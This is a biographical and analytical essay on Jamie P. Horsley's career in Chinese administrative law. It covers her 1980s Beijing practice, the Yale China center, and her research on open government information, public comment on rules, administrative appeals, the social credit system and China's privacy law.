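# Jamie P. Horsley's career in Chinese administrative law and data regulation

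## From law practice in Beijing to Yale and Brookings

Jamie P. Horsley is an American lawyer who studies how Chinese government agencies make rules, what they publish, and what people can do when an agency breaks the law. She is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Her writing carries weight partly because she learned the subject by finding and applying Chinese regulations for clients when officials kept many of them secret, and later by working with some of the officials who draft them. She had spent decades working on China's ordinary bureaucracy before she turned to its new rules on personal data and algorithms.

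Horsley became interested in China while studying anthropology at Stanford (BA 1972). She then earned an MA in Chinese studies at the University of Michigan in 1975, with a year of advanced Mandarin in Taipei, and a JD from Harvard Law School in 1978. Her Brookings profile, *Jamie P. Horsley*, also lists a 1990 diploma in Chinese law from the University of East Asia. By then she had been advising companies in China for most of a decade.

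### A lawyer without an office

Horsley first practiced law at Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison in San Francisco, from August 1978 to September 1981, as China was reopening to foreign business. The Communist Party endorsed an "open-door policy" in late 1978, and in July 1979 the legislature passed a law that let foreigners form joint ventures with Chinese partners. Few investors managed to use it at first, and *Ventures in the China Trade* (1981), a law journal article by an American practitioner, described the law's promise as still largely unfulfilled.

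In 1981 the law firm Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison took on Jerome Cohen, who had founded Harvard's center for East Asian legal studies. Cohen persuaded Horsley, a former student of his, to represent the firm in Beijing, where she worked out of Room 1636 of the Beijing Hotel from October 1981 to March 1984. In recollections that Paul, Weiss (2018) published, Cohen said that his most important China client had at first doubted whether a woman should be its lawyer there, but three years later was very sorry to lose her.

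The firm dates its Beijing office to 1981, but Horsley (1985), in *Doing Business with the People's Republic of China*, explained that foreign lawyers could not open a formal office or appear in court for a client, and that only Chinese citizens could qualify as lawyers. Most foreign lawyers who stayed for long registered as teachers or "foreign experts" lecturing for a Chinese organisation, or as a client's resident representative. The Ministry of Justice knew this and tolerated it as long as nobody put up a sign or handed out name cards. The published rules on business registration did not forbid law firms. The ban was ministry policy, and the ministry could have dropped it by its own decision. It was slow to do so, and The Christian Science Monitor's *In China, Meese offers counsel* reports that in August 1987 the US attorney general, Edwin Meese, was still asking China to let foreign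 lawyers practise.

Within those limits, a resident lawyer could draft contracts, sit in on negotiations, lobby informally for new legislation and get to know officials who could explain the rules. But typewriters were scarce, the authorities regularly tapped telephones, and hotel security staff routinely searched rooms. Some businesspeople broke off negotiations and flew to Tokyo or Hong Kong to make a sensitive call to head office.

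Finding out what the law was took more ingenuity. Between 1979 and late 1984 China adopted more than 34 laws, 260 decrees and regulations and 530 local regulations, but no official series published them all. The gazette that the State Council, China's central government, started in 1979 carried only a selection. Many regulations were *neibu* (for internal government use), and officials withheld them even from companies that had to follow them. A Chinese negotiator might say a ruling existed but decline to show it.

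The laws that did appear lacked detail. The 1979 statute required a joint venture to be a limited liability company but did not define the term, and the implementing regulations followed only four years later. No national law covered "cooperative ventures", in which the partners fix their shares by contract rather than by equity, although more than a thousand were already operating. It was unclear whether the partners' liability was limited, or whether the venture or its partners owed the tax. Lawyers wrote the missing rules into the contract and had the competent agency approve it. They relied on officials' assurances and an article of the 1985 law on foreign contracts to keep an approved contract valid even if later legislation contradicted it.

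There was also little recourse if an answer was wrong. At meetings in January 1983, lawyers from a state trade body told Horsley that they took "legal responsibility" for their written opinions. They meant that they would check carefully with the authorities before signing, not that they would pay damages for a mistake. The idea that an opinion could be mistaken seemed ludicrous to them.

The article shows a commercial lawyer's optimism. Horsley ends by praising the Chinese as quick learners, at a time when American lawyers' groups were lobbying for permission to open offices. Still, the obstacles she encountered, secret rules and officials whom nobody could hold to their answers, are problems of administrative law. She dealt with them in business twenty years before she began researching them.

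After Beijing she worked in New York and Washington, and Paul, Weiss made her a partner in July 1986. In the late 1980s she was managing partner of the firm's practice in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. Larry Bates, who headed the Beijing office under her supervision, recalled complex regulatory questions that often had no precedents. Her partnership ended in August 1991 according to her 2024 CV and in 1996 according to her profile page, both posted by Brookings under the title *Jamie P. Horsley*. The later date is hard to reconcile with the diplomatic and corporate jobs she held between those years.

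She wrote a good deal in these years, mostly for business readers and on narrow, practical subjects. Nearly all of them concerned what a particular agency would allow. An earlier Brookings CV, also titled *Jamie P. Horsley* and dated 2017, lists a manual on operating in China, written with David Foster and updated from 1983 to 1991, and articles on foreign exchange, company registration, labour and intellectual property. In the China Business Review (1988) she advised banks on how to judge whether Chinese borrowers were worth the risk. The same year she wrote about a new law on cooperative ventures, an area where she had described a gap in 1985.

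Paul, Weiss has since left Beijing. Above the Law's *Top 25 Biglaw Firm Is the Latest to Shutter an Office* (2024) counted it as the thirteenth American firm to leave the Chinese market in eighteen months.

### Embassies, Motorola and village elections

In November 1991 Horsley became commercial attaché and first secretary at the US embassy in Manila. Two years later she took the same post in Beijing, where she stayed until September 1995. A commercial attaché helps companies from home sell and invest in the host country, so the work probably resembled her old practice, though she now represented the US government. American policy on China was beginning to link trade and law. When President Bill Clinton renewed China's trading status in May 1994, he also declared support for Chinese efforts to promote the rule of law, though little came of it for another three years.

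The American telecommunications equipment maker Motorola employed Horsley from October 1995 to December 1998 as a vice president of its international arm and director of government relations for China. Such a job involves learning which approvals a product needs and making the company's case to the ministries that grant them. In 2001 she published two articles on Chinese telecommunications rules and how membership of the World Trade Organization would affect them.

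From January 1999 to March 2002, Horsley was a consultant to the China village elections project of the Carter Center, the nonprofit that former president Jimmy Carter founded. Chinese villagers elect committees to manage local affairs. Horsley wrote about the legal aspects of the practice and, in the title of a 2001 article, described it as a "training ground for democratization". She had previously written about what officials owed to investors, but in this work and most of her writing since, she has focused on what they owe to Chinese residents.

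### The Yale center

Horsley joined Yale Law School's China Law Center in April 2002. Its founder, the constitutional lawyer Paul Gewirtz, had taken leave from Yale in 1997 to work at the State Department, where he proposed that the United States and China cooperate on legal reform. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to the idea at their October 1997 summit. In *The U.S.-China Rule of Law Initiative*, Gewirtz (2003) recalled that the Chinese side would not accept "rule of law" in the title and settled for "Cooperation in the Field of Law".

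Congress gave the initiative no dedicated money for several years, and according to Nelson's *US-China Legal Cooperation Fund*, only a handful of American organisations were funding such projects in China in the spring of 1999. That year Gewirtz and Jonathan Hecht, a scholar of Chinese law who had advised on the initiative, founded the center at Yale. Besides teaching and research, the center chooses fields in which Chinese scholars or officials are drafting reforms, brings in American specialists, and keeps the two groups working together through research visits, workshops and informal talks. Gewirtz thought these long projects were far more valuable than one-off conferences and study tours. The early projects ranged from criminal evidence to business licensing. One of the first that Horsley worked on came from the State Council's legislative office, which wanted to study American credit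 reporting.

In Beijing in 1998, a reporter asked Gewirtz how he could be sure that such work was not just helping an unfair system to punish people more efficiently. Gewirtz did not claim to be sure. He thought outsiders should keep criticising China while they helped its reformers, and conceded that in cases involving political dissidents "all bets are off". He also described how a 1996 reform had backfired. China cut down the file that prosecutors sent to the court before a criminal trial, so that judges would not prejudge the case, but defendants had been learning the evidence against them from that file, and many arguably ended up worse off. In 2003 he said that it was too early for a definitive judgement on the center's results, which was fair. He had no doubt that its work had at least brought new ideas to the Chinese side, though he was assessing a programme he had built himself.

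Horsley was executive director until July 2016, and Gewirtz was director throughout. An older staff list in *China Law Center*, a page on the wiki SourceWatch, names her as deputy director, so her title may have changed. Grants, alumni gifts and law school money funded the center. The largest recorded grant from those years was $10 million over five years from the Hewlett Foundation, according to *US$10 Million Donation For The China Law Center Of Yale Law School* (2007).

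The center has had its present name since March 2016. Welitzkin (2016) reported in *Yale receives $30m gift for China Center* that Joseph Tsai, a Yale law graduate and executive vice chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, gave $30 million, and that the school renamed the center after his father, Paul Tsai. According to the Yale Daily News, Paul Tsai was the first student from Taiwan to earn Yale's doctorate in law. Gewirtz told the newspaper that the gift would put the center on a "solid footing".

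Horsley was a fellow at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington from September 2015 to June 2016, the academic year before she stepped down. This may be why the Brookings profile ends her directorship in 2015, a year earlier than the CV. According to the Wilson Center's *Jamie P. Horsley* page, her project dealt with "underreported reforms" meant to restrain state power and how the Chinese public was using them to press its claims.

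She became a senior fellow at the Yale center in August 2016 and a lecturer at the law school in January 2017. Brookings made her a visiting fellow of its John L. Thornton China Center in September 2016 and a nonresident senior fellow in September 2022. The two centers have worked together formally since 2018. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Paul Tsai China Center to collaborate with Brookings Institution* (2018) announced plans that included joint research and an annual symposium.

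The Yale-China Association's *Yale-China Board of Trustees* page lists both fellowships as her current positions. The page must date from 2025 or later, since it gives her term as a trustee as 2019 to 2025. According to her biography there, she studied and worked in Greater China for 13 years before Yale, and her more recent topics are privacy and data governance.

### The Chinese state and the ranking of its rules

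The National People's Congress, China's legislature, normally meets once a year, and its Standing Committee acts for it between meetings. The State Council is the central government. It supervises the ministries and, through the provinces, local governments down to the townships. The Communist Party leads both bodies, sets policy and chooses senior officials. A Party decision often comes before the law that carries it out.

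Below the constitution, national legal documents rank in this order, and a lower one may not contradict a higher one.

| Document | Issued by | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Open government information regulations (2007) |
| Departmental rule | One or more central agencies | Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022) |
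| Policy document | Any of many government bodies | Notices, opinions and plans |

Officials follow policy documents closely, and much Chinese policy starts in them. The documents are not legislation, however, and in theory an agency cannot use one to create a new punishment.

Administrative law governs how government agencies make rules, grant licences, impose punishments and answer for what they do. If an agency revokes a shop's licence, administrative law determines whether the agency had to give reasons and hear the owner first. The owner can appeal inside the government, a procedure called administrative reconsideration, or sue the agency under the Administrative Litigation Law of 1989.

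## Her work on open government and administrative procedure

Horsley's three main questions overlap in practice: what agencies must publish, how the public takes part in their decisions, and how a person can challenge them. In *Will Engaging China Promote Good Governance?*, Horsley (2017) describes villagers who suspected that someone had faked a survey of local residents. The law required the survey before officials could approve a nearby facility. The villagers asked the local environmental bureau for the survey's details, and the bureau refused. They appealed, and the Ministry of Environmental Protection ordered the bureau to release them once it had protected personal information.

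### Open government information

When Horsley practised in Beijing in the 1980s, no national rule gave people a right to see government records. The city of Guangzhou adopted China's first such rules in 2002. Other cities and provinces followed, and national regulations went onto the legislative agenda in 2003. *RTI in China* (2015), a chapter by the free-expression organisation Article 19, gives campaigners within China only a small part in this, and mentions pressure from anti-corruption groups and the World Trade Organization. Horsley emphasises officials' own reasons, which were that people who now ran their own businesses needed information and that a better-informed public could help to expose corruption. Kim and O'Brien, in *Understanding Experimentation and Implementation*, found that local trials could falter when local leaders were unwilling to carry them out.

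The State Council issued the Open Government Information (OGI) Regulations in April 2007, effective May 2008. Horsley's center at Yale prepared an English translation, which the Asia Society posted as *Regulations on Open Government Information of the People's Republic of China* (2007). The regulations apply from the ministries down to the townships, and they gave the public a right to request records and to sue if an agency refused. Horsley called this a remarkable commitment for a one-party state.

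The State Council revised the regulations in 2019. The current version, available in English as China Law Translate's *Open Government Information Regulations of the P.R.C* (2019), requires agencies to publish certain records without waiting for a request. These records include their rules and policy documents, budgets, fees, licensing conditions, procurement results, and inspections of food, drugs and the environment.

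To request any other record, a person applies in writing with a name and contact details and describes the record well enough for staff to find it. The agency has 20 working days to answer and can extend that by another 20. If it refuses, it must give reasons. The applicant can then complain to a higher authority or seek administrative reconsideration, and until 2024 could also go straight to court.

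Agencies must withhold state secrets and anything that might endanger national security, public security, economic security or social stability. They may withhold internal administrative records, documents from decisions still in progress, and law enforcement files. If a request concerns a company's commercial information, the agency must ask the company, which has 15 working days to object. If the objection is reasonable, the agency normally withholds the information, but it can still disclose it if the public interest outweighs the harm. The company can sue to stop the disclosure, but Horsley noted in *Open government developments in China* (2019) that the regulations do not explicitly require the agency to wait long enough for the company to do so.

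Horsley thought the 2019 revision strengthened transparency. It made disclosure the norm and removed the "needs test", under which agencies could refuse applicants who had no special need for a record in their work, life or research. It also dropped the threat of punishment for officials who released information they should have withheld. The revision added explicit exemptions for internal, unfinished and enforcement records, and she described these exemptions as internationally recognised.

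Other assessments are less favorable. RTI Rating's *China*, part of a project that scores right-to-information laws around the world, praises the procedures but finds no independent appeals body and no clear rule that the public interest can override an exemption. Secrecy laws also take precedence over the regulations. Decoding China considers the official definition of a state secret far too broad and notes that officials can apply it retroactively. Chen (2018) argues in *Circumventing Transparency* that the party-state's older controls on information continued after 2008, and that agencies use them to avoid both disclosure and judicial review.

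People used the regulations anyway. In 2015 the central and provincial governments answered nearly 600,000 requests and handled 22,000 administrative appeals and 16,000 lawsuits over disclosure. By the end of 2018 agencies had received some 3.8 million requests. Most applicants wanted information about their own lives, such as land or social security records. One Beijing lawyer told a seminar that his firm had filed 7,000 requests in one year for clients whose land the government was taking. Others had wider aims, such as opening up budgets, which were still a state secret when the State Council adopted the regulations. Horsley credits press coverage of citizens' requests with helping to make budgets public. Researchers at Peking University graded agencies on their compliance and failed all but two central departments in the first year. They later advised some of the agencies on how to improve.

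How often a lawsuit helps is less clear. In 2017 Horsley put the public's average success rate at 10 percent. In 2019 she cited an analysis of 5,000 decisions, more than a third of which applicants won at least in part. The two figures may measure different things, because many of the wins in the later analysis only required the agency to reply or reconsider its reply. Neither shows how many people eventually got the document they requested.

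### Comments on draft rules

China has no general law on administrative procedure. Scholars supported by The Asia Foundation were drafting one in the early 2000s, but the national effort stalled in 2003. The rules on public participation are therefore spread across several laws and regulations.

The central mechanism is notice and comment, which Chinese officials borrowed from the United States. An agency publishes a draft, normally for at least 30 days, and anyone can send in objections. A government legal office then reviews the draft and may publish it a second time. The United States uses this procedure for agency rules, but China extended it to bills before the national legislature, which Horsley thought might be the only legislature to do this routinely. In *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), she analysed amendments that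 added the 30-day period to the State Council's own rulemaking procedures. Ministries and local governments must now hold hearings on controversial rules. Hearings are optional for State Council regulations, and the State Council had never held one when she wrote.

Horsley gives examples of drafts that changed after publication. An early draft of the revised Environmental Protection Law allowed public interest lawsuits but tightly restricted who could bring them. After consultation, the final version in principle let about 700 environmental groups sue. The legislature also softened parts of its law on foreign NGOs after heavy criticism. These examples suggest that public comments influenced the laws, but outsiders cannot easily check this because, when she wrote, the legislature published only the number of comments, not their text.

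She has also collected complaints about how ministries consult the public. The US-China Business Council's *Rulemaking in China*, which reports a talk she gave, says many ministries had allowed 15 days or less for comments on major regulations, posted drafts in obscure places, or gave no feedback on the comments they received. The Foreign Investment Law drew 1,399 submissions from 391 people and organisations, which she said "doesn't seem like a whole lot". A 2012 labour law amendment had drawn 557,000 comments. Shen, a law professor at Peking University, wrote more bluntly in *Participatory Rulemaking in China Needs Even More Effort* that the revised procedures would not guarantee effective participation.

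In June 2025, when the Ministry of Justice proposed changes to the procedures for State Council regulations, Horsley published an annotated translation and an overview. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) explains that the existing procedures already let the State Council skip consultation if it chose. The draft added a fast track for urgent regulations and asked agencies to justify their proposals in more detail. The final version took effect on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that the fast track covers narrow changes on which there is no significant disagreement. In a People's Daily interview by Zhang (2026), the first improvement a justice ministry official listed was a clear statement that the Communist Party leads the work.

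Government decisions that are not rules, such as plans for chemical plants, waste incinerators and highways, have set off large protests, often because residents heard about them too late. After 15 years of local experiments, the State Council issued interim regulations on major administrative decisions, in force since September 2019. Horsley translated them and wrote an overview for the website China Law Translate in April 2024. The regulations apply to governments above the township level and cover important policies and plans as well as construction projects, according to *Interim regulations on decision-making given shape* (2019). Before deciding, officials must involve the public, consult experts, assess the risks, have lawyers check that the decision is legal, and deliberate collectively.

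In 2019 she called the regulations a major step towards accountability, but pointed out that they lack detailed procedures the public might enforce. Officials can choose how to consult, so residents who think a consultation was a sham may struggle to show which rule it broke.

### Appeals inside the government

Suing an agency became easier after the legislature amended the Administrative Litigation Law in 2014. Lawsuits against the state rose 55 percent in 2015, and He, a Chinese administrative law scholar, found that plaintiffs won slightly more often.

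Administrative reconsideration, an appeal within the government, had a poor reputation. Experts in Caixin's *Why Chinese Citizens Sidestep Flawed System to Challenge Official Punishments* (2021) said it had to become fairer, more professional and more neutral to win the public over. One advantage over a lawsuit is that the reviewing body can correct a decision that is improper but legal, while a court mostly considers legality.

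The legislature published a draft revision of the Administrative Reconsideration Law in October 2022 and another in June 2023. Horsley wrote observations on the first in January 2023 and on the second that August, and NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People's Republic of China* recommends both as analysis of the bill. The drafts differ starting with the first article, which in the 2022 version aimed to "guarantee and supervise" agencies in using their powers. NPC Observer's comparison (2023) shows that the 2023 version put "supervise" first and added the aim of building a law-based government. Caixin's *China Bolsters Law to Resolve Disputes Between Government and Its Citizens* (2023) reported that the second draft would also strengthen the committees that advise on cases.

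The legislature adopted the revised Administrative Reconsideration Law on 1 September 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. Chen, Zheng and Lyu write in *Key revisions to the Administrative Reconsideration Law* that it widens the range of disputes people can bring and is meant to make reconsideration the "main channel" for resolving them. Article 23, which AFD China's *Highlights Of The Revision Of The Administrative Reconsideration Law* (2024) discusses, adds to the cases that must go through reconsideration before a court will hear them, which now include refusals to disclose government information.

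Luo (2025), in *Internalizing Public Disputes*, sees a deliberate shift under Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, away from the courts and towards a procedure run by the government itself. This has mixed implications for Horsley's third question. An applicant may get a quicker answer from a body with wider powers, but has to wait longer for a judge, just when judges had become easier to reach. The procedure's scope has kept growing. Yang (2026) reported in China Daily that implementing rules in force since July 2026 clarify that people can challenge their placement on official credit blacklists.

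### What the Party is exempt from

All these procedures bind administrative agencies but not the Communist Party, and Horsley has followed what happens when work moves from the agencies to the Party.

Her clearest example is the National Supervision Commission, the anti-corruption body that China set up in March 2018. It took over from several agencies, including the Ministry of Supervision. The ministry shared offices and staff with the Party's discipline commission but counted as an administrative agency, so it was at least nominally subject to the OGI regulations, and it published an annual report and a budget. The new commission also shares offices with the Party body, but officials classify it as a political body. Horsley concluded in *What's so controversial about China's new anti-corruption body?* that administrative law therefore does not apply to it. The commission can hold suspects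 in secret for up to six months without a lawyer. Suspects can ask a higher supervision body to review their treatment, but the law does not let them appeal further to a court.

The Party adopted its own disclosure rules on a trial basis in December 2017. They require Party organisations to publish their main decisions, appointments and disciplinary cases. In *The Chinese Communist Party's experiment with transparency*, Horsley found that the rules mostly codified existing practice. They exempt "party secrets" without defining them, and give no one a right to request documents or appeal a failure to disclose. Superiors enforce the rules through annual reports and Party discipline. Horsley still saw them as cautious support for openness.

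She was more worried a year later. Horsley (2019), in *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, describes two legal systems side by side. The "normal" one handles most people's business and has become more professional. The "exceptional" one deals with people the Party regards as enemies, such as activist lawyers and the more than a million people detained in Xinjiang, and there is no public standard for who belongs in it. She was concerned that Party leadership was also spreading into the normal system. The Party and the State Council increasingly issued joint regulations, on subjects as ordinary as environmental protection. These count as internal Party regulations, so the requirements for public comment and disclosure do not apply. The 2018 reorganisation also merged more state offices into Party ones.

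Horsley did not think the outcome was settled. She suggested that Party review of draft rules might turn out to be somewhat like the White House budget office's review of American ones, which checks that they fit the president's priorities. That comparison seems generous, because American courts can strike down a rule after the White House has approved it, and she notes that the Chinese public can sue an agency but cannot hold the Party to account in that way.

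### Should Americans help?

Horsley has long argued that Americans should work with Chinese officials on law. In 2017 she cited open government as evidence that engagement had produced results, because Chinese drafters had studied American disclosure law and rulemaking. She made her fullest case in *Revitalizing Law and Governance Collaboration with China*, which Brookings and the Yale center published in November 2020. The Trump administration had let official programmes decline over the previous four years.

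Horsley lists many results of foreign engagement with China. Exchanges on intellectual property helped bring about specialised courts, where foreign plaintiffs were winning most of their patent cases. American pressure and advice contributed to the 30-day comment period. She also sees foreign influence in criminal justice, where China returned the final decision on death sentences to its top court and executions fell sharply. The Yale center's projects with Chinese drafters were part of the same effort. After China restricted foreign NGOs in 2017, American universities were among the few private channels left.

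Horsley wanted Washington to review the old programmes and restart those that had worked, while avoiding talks that let China stall. She also wanted US officials to learn more about Chinese law. The US trade representative had criticised China for not publishing certain "binding legal measures" that were not binding, and failed to tell Congress that China had made the 30-day comment period a legal requirement.

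The paper shows that Americans were involved in many reforms, but not how many would have happened without them. Horsley concedes that domestic pressure largely drove the changes in criminal law. She had also spent 14 years running a center that did this kind of work.

A more serious objection is that the reforms may strengthen the Party without restraining it. Zhang and Ginsburg, law professors at Yale and Chicago, argue that many Chinese people now see legality as a source of legitimacy, so leaders gain popularity by empowering courts and posing as champions of law against corrupt bureaucrats. On that view, a villager who wins an appeal against a county bureau has also helped Beijing discipline the county. Horsley's work supports much of this. She writes that the Party adopted open government to make its rule more effective and more legitimate, and in her 2018 and 2019 articles she shows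 how the Party moved powers outside the procedures she had spent years studying.

She replies that cooperation "has not been, and should not be, premised" on changing one-party rule. She argues that Americans should confront China over repression, but that most Chinese people deal with the ordinary legal system, whose fairness matters to them. There is some evidence of practical benefits. *China's approach to governance reform* compares provinces over time and links greater transparency to lower corruption, and more participation to better compliance and fewer disputes over labour and the environment. It is the introduction to a book whose authors acknowledged a large intellectual debt to Horsley at a Brookings (2017) event.

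This is a reasonable defence of the work, though it does not refute the objection. A government with less corruption and fewer disputes is probably also more secure. Horsley in effect accepts that trade-off to help people who need a land record or want to contest a fine. Someone who thinks the Party's hold on power is the main problem could accept all her evidence and still reject it.

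## Her writing on social credit and privacy law

Horsley's work on data began in 2002, when the Yale center studied American credit reporting for the State Council. In *Jamie Horsley on Data Privacy and China's Social Credit System*, an interview for the Carter Center's U.S.-China Perception Monitor, she explained that Chinese people were increasingly doing business with strangers, fraud and counterfeiting were common, and officials wanted to find out who could be trusted. The Chinese word for credit can also mean trust, and the center called its work the Social Trust Project in English.

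### From credit reports to social credit

American credit reports show how people repay loans and pay bills, and banks, landlords and employers use them with the person's consent. Chinese officials wanted a similar system for companies as well as individuals. When its launch was delayed, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, started a narrower one that shared confidential records only within the financial system.

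Regulators separately required every company to have an online record showing its registration details, fines and court judgments. Horsley recalls that foreign lawyers liked these records because they helped them check on Chinese companies.

The third set of records came from the courts. Many people ignored judgments ordering them to pay, and the Supreme People's Court had little power to force them. It published a list of defaulters and persuaded other agencies to stop them from buying things like luxury goods and first-class train tickets. People who could not pay had to reach an arrangement with the court.

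The government eventually grouped all three under "social credit", and in 2014 the State Council published a plan for a nationwide system by 2020. In the interview Horsley called the result "a rather brilliant regulatory innovation". Her center had helped with the early research, so she may be more sympathetic than most to the system's original purpose.

### The missing score

In October 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, described social credit as an Orwellian system for controlling almost every part of life. Horsley replied the next month in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that no such system existed, at least as people usually described it. Chinese authorities were not giving each citizen a single score.

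China had a patchwork of databases and blacklists. Agencies record whether companies and individuals obey the law and keep their contracts, share the records with each other, and publish some of them on a national website, Credit China. An agency can blacklist a serious offender, and other agencies that have signed a "joint punishment" agreement then add their own restrictions. For example, a company on the food regulator's blacklist may find it harder to get permission to trade securities (Jeremy Daum, *Untrustworthy*, Verfassungsblog, 2019).

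These restrictions come on top of the ordinary penalty for the offence. Creemers (2018), in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, calls the process disproportionate by design. He counted more than a dozen national blacklists. More than 40 departments and organisations helped enforce the court defaulter list, which could affect a person's flights, loans and job prospects.

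Horsley traced the mistaken idea of a universal social credit score to several sources. The payments company Ant Financial scored its customers in a rewards programme called Sesame Credit, which journalists often mistook for a government pilot. A few dozen towns and cities ran scoring schemes. Translators often rendered the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring". Every company had a "social credit code", which was only an ID number.

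The system did not hold data on everyone, though people also assumed that it did. In 2018 someone who had never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment was unlikely to be in it. The government based its punishments on published legal standards, not on people's shopping habits, social behaviour or political loyalty as such. Private rewards programmes did take shopping and social behaviour into account, but customers chose to join them.

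Specialists have largely agreed with her about the score. Creemers had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier, and Brussee later called the score "more bogeyman than reality" in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS.

Horsley thought the real system could still harm people. Pooling so much data made leaks more dangerous, and 85 percent of people in one survey in China said their data had already leaked. The standards for blacklisting were not always clear, and agencies did not always notify people or let them contest a listing. Some restrictions continued after they should have ended. One man was refused a credit card because his bank did not know he had been taken off a blacklist. A university wrongly turned away a student because the student's father had not repaid a loan. Horsley also warned that the party-state might yet build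 a citizen score calculated by opaque algorithms.

Most of these are complaints that she had long made about ordinary agencies.

### Local scores and political offences

The best-known evidence for the other side came from Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province. Mistreanu (2018) reported from there for Foreign Policy in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, which ran with a subheading about a "massive experiment in ranking and monitoring Chinese citizens". Creemers confirms that residents who broke rules there could drop in rank and lose access to government jobs and contracts.

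Horsley had included such places in her few dozen, so the dispute is mainly about how much they matter. Daum, her colleague at Yale, found that residents lost points for breaking the law, not for their general behaviour. The effects were so small that most people did not know the schemes existed, and a drunk driver faced far harsher penalties in the criminal courts. Rongcheng is therefore weak evidence of a plan to score the whole country, though it shows that some local officials were willing to rank residents.

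The New Republic's *How Do You Control 1.4 Billion People?* cites a warning from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that the authorities would use social credit policies to discourage protest. Horsley accepts that they could. China punishes people for reporting on protests, spreading rumours online and, in Xinjiang, growing "abnormal" beards, and an agency could blacklist someone for any of these.

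She replies that the security services have their own databases and do not need social credit to find or punish their targets. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* partly supports her, finding that more invasive security platforms had advanced quickly and with far fewer limits, but also that social credit left room for political influence. Daum asks whether the problem is the enforcement or the unjust laws behind it. The laws are mostly to blame, but joint punishment makes them harsher, since a person fined for an online post could then lose a professional licence.

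### Grades for companies

Horsley's 2018 statement that the social credit system did not itself produce scores or grades is now out of date. In March 2026 the State Council's general office issued the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which provides for companies to receive national grades from A to D. The plan does not cover individuals, so her main claim still holds. She had already worded the point about scores more carefully in the Carter Center interview, saying that the system produced no overall numeric scores, "and certainly not on individuals".

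The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, gives each company an overall grade, and the regulator of each industry can add its own. They must reassess companies at least once a year and publish the rules they use. A company with a D overall cannot get an A from its industry regulator. Regulators treat companies according to their industry grade, and the plan encourages banks to consider public credit grades when they set loan terms. It also encourages online platforms to send more traffic to trustworthy sellers and to act together against untrustworthy ones.

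A company that disputes its grade can complain to the department that issued it. This is a weak safeguard because the department is reviewing its own work. The plan does not mention administrative reconsideration, which people can use to challenge a blacklisting.

China still had no general law on social credit in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The legislature added the subject to its plans in 2018, and officials had a first internal draft in 2020, according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*. The NDRC and the central bank released a version for public comment in 2022, which Huld describes in *Building China's Social Credit System*. In June 2024 the NDRC promised to speed up legislation, as iChongqing's *China moves to improve social credit system* (2024) reported.

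The government has kept building the system through policy documents and agency rules. In March 2025 China's State Council and the Party leadership published a guideline with 23 measures, and the NDRC acknowledged that the existing rules were inconsistent. Some of the newer rules address problems that Horsley raised in 2018. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reports a national catalogue of 13 categories of information that agencies may treat as public credit records, and a list of 14 punitive measures. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025) describes new NDRC rules, in force since April 2026, on clearing a bad record, or "credit repair". Under the grading plan, Credit China must also tell private credit agencies when a company has cleared its record, and they must update their files, a requirement that would have helped the man who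 was refused a credit card if a similar one had covered individuals.

### What the draft privacy law asked of the state

When Horsley wrote about social credit in 2018, China had no general privacy law. The legislature published a first draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in October 2020. Most commentators focused on what it would mean for companies, but Horsley's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (DigiChina, 2021) examined what it would mean for the government.

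The draft covered all state organs, including courts, legislatures, military commissions and even the supervision commissions, the anti-corruption bodies that she had found to be outside administrative law. Article 34 allowed a state organ to handle personal information only within its legal powers and as far as its duties required. The organ normally had to tell people what it was doing with their information and get their consent.

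The draft's exceptions for state organs were broad. Article 13 let a state organ use data without consent when it needed to do so to carry out its legal duties, respond to an emergency or act in the public interest. Article 35 waived both notice and consent where a law or State Council regulation required secrecy, or where giving notice or seeking consent would "impede" the organ's work. Horsley presumed that this would cover national security and law enforcement. The draft also had rules on automated decisions and cameras in public places.

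Article 36 barred state organs from publishing personal information or giving it to others, including other state organs, unless the person consented or a law or State Council regulation allowed it. This could have caused problems for social credit, which depends on agencies sharing data, because, as Horsley pointed out, most of that sharing was governed by policy documents rather than law.

The draft offered several remedies. Horsley considered how each might work against the state.

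| Draft article | Remedy | Use against a state organ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 to 47 | See and copy one's data, correct errors, delete data collected illegally | People could already see and correct their own records under the open government regulations |
| 61 | Complain to the responsible department | Most state organs already took complaints online |
| 63 | Record the violation in the offender's credit file | Agencies and their staff have credit files too |
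| 64 | Have a higher body order a correction and discipline officials | Other laws already provided for this |
| 65 | Claim compensation | People should be able to sue an administrative agency, but the draft set out no procedure |
| 66 | Have procuratorates (state prosecutors) sue over large-scale violations | Beijing's leaders had endorsed such suits against agencies as well as companies |
| 67 | Prosecute crimes | The state already prosecuted staff, including police, who leaked or sold data |

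Individuals would have had trouble using the courts. In December 2020 the Supreme People's Court added privacy and personal information disputes to its list of civil claims, which made it easier to sue a company or another person, but it did not add them to the list for lawsuits against agencies. Courts also could not hear administrative cases about defence or foreign policy, and they avoided national security cases. Horsley doubted that anyone could get compensation from a legislature or a court without new procedures.

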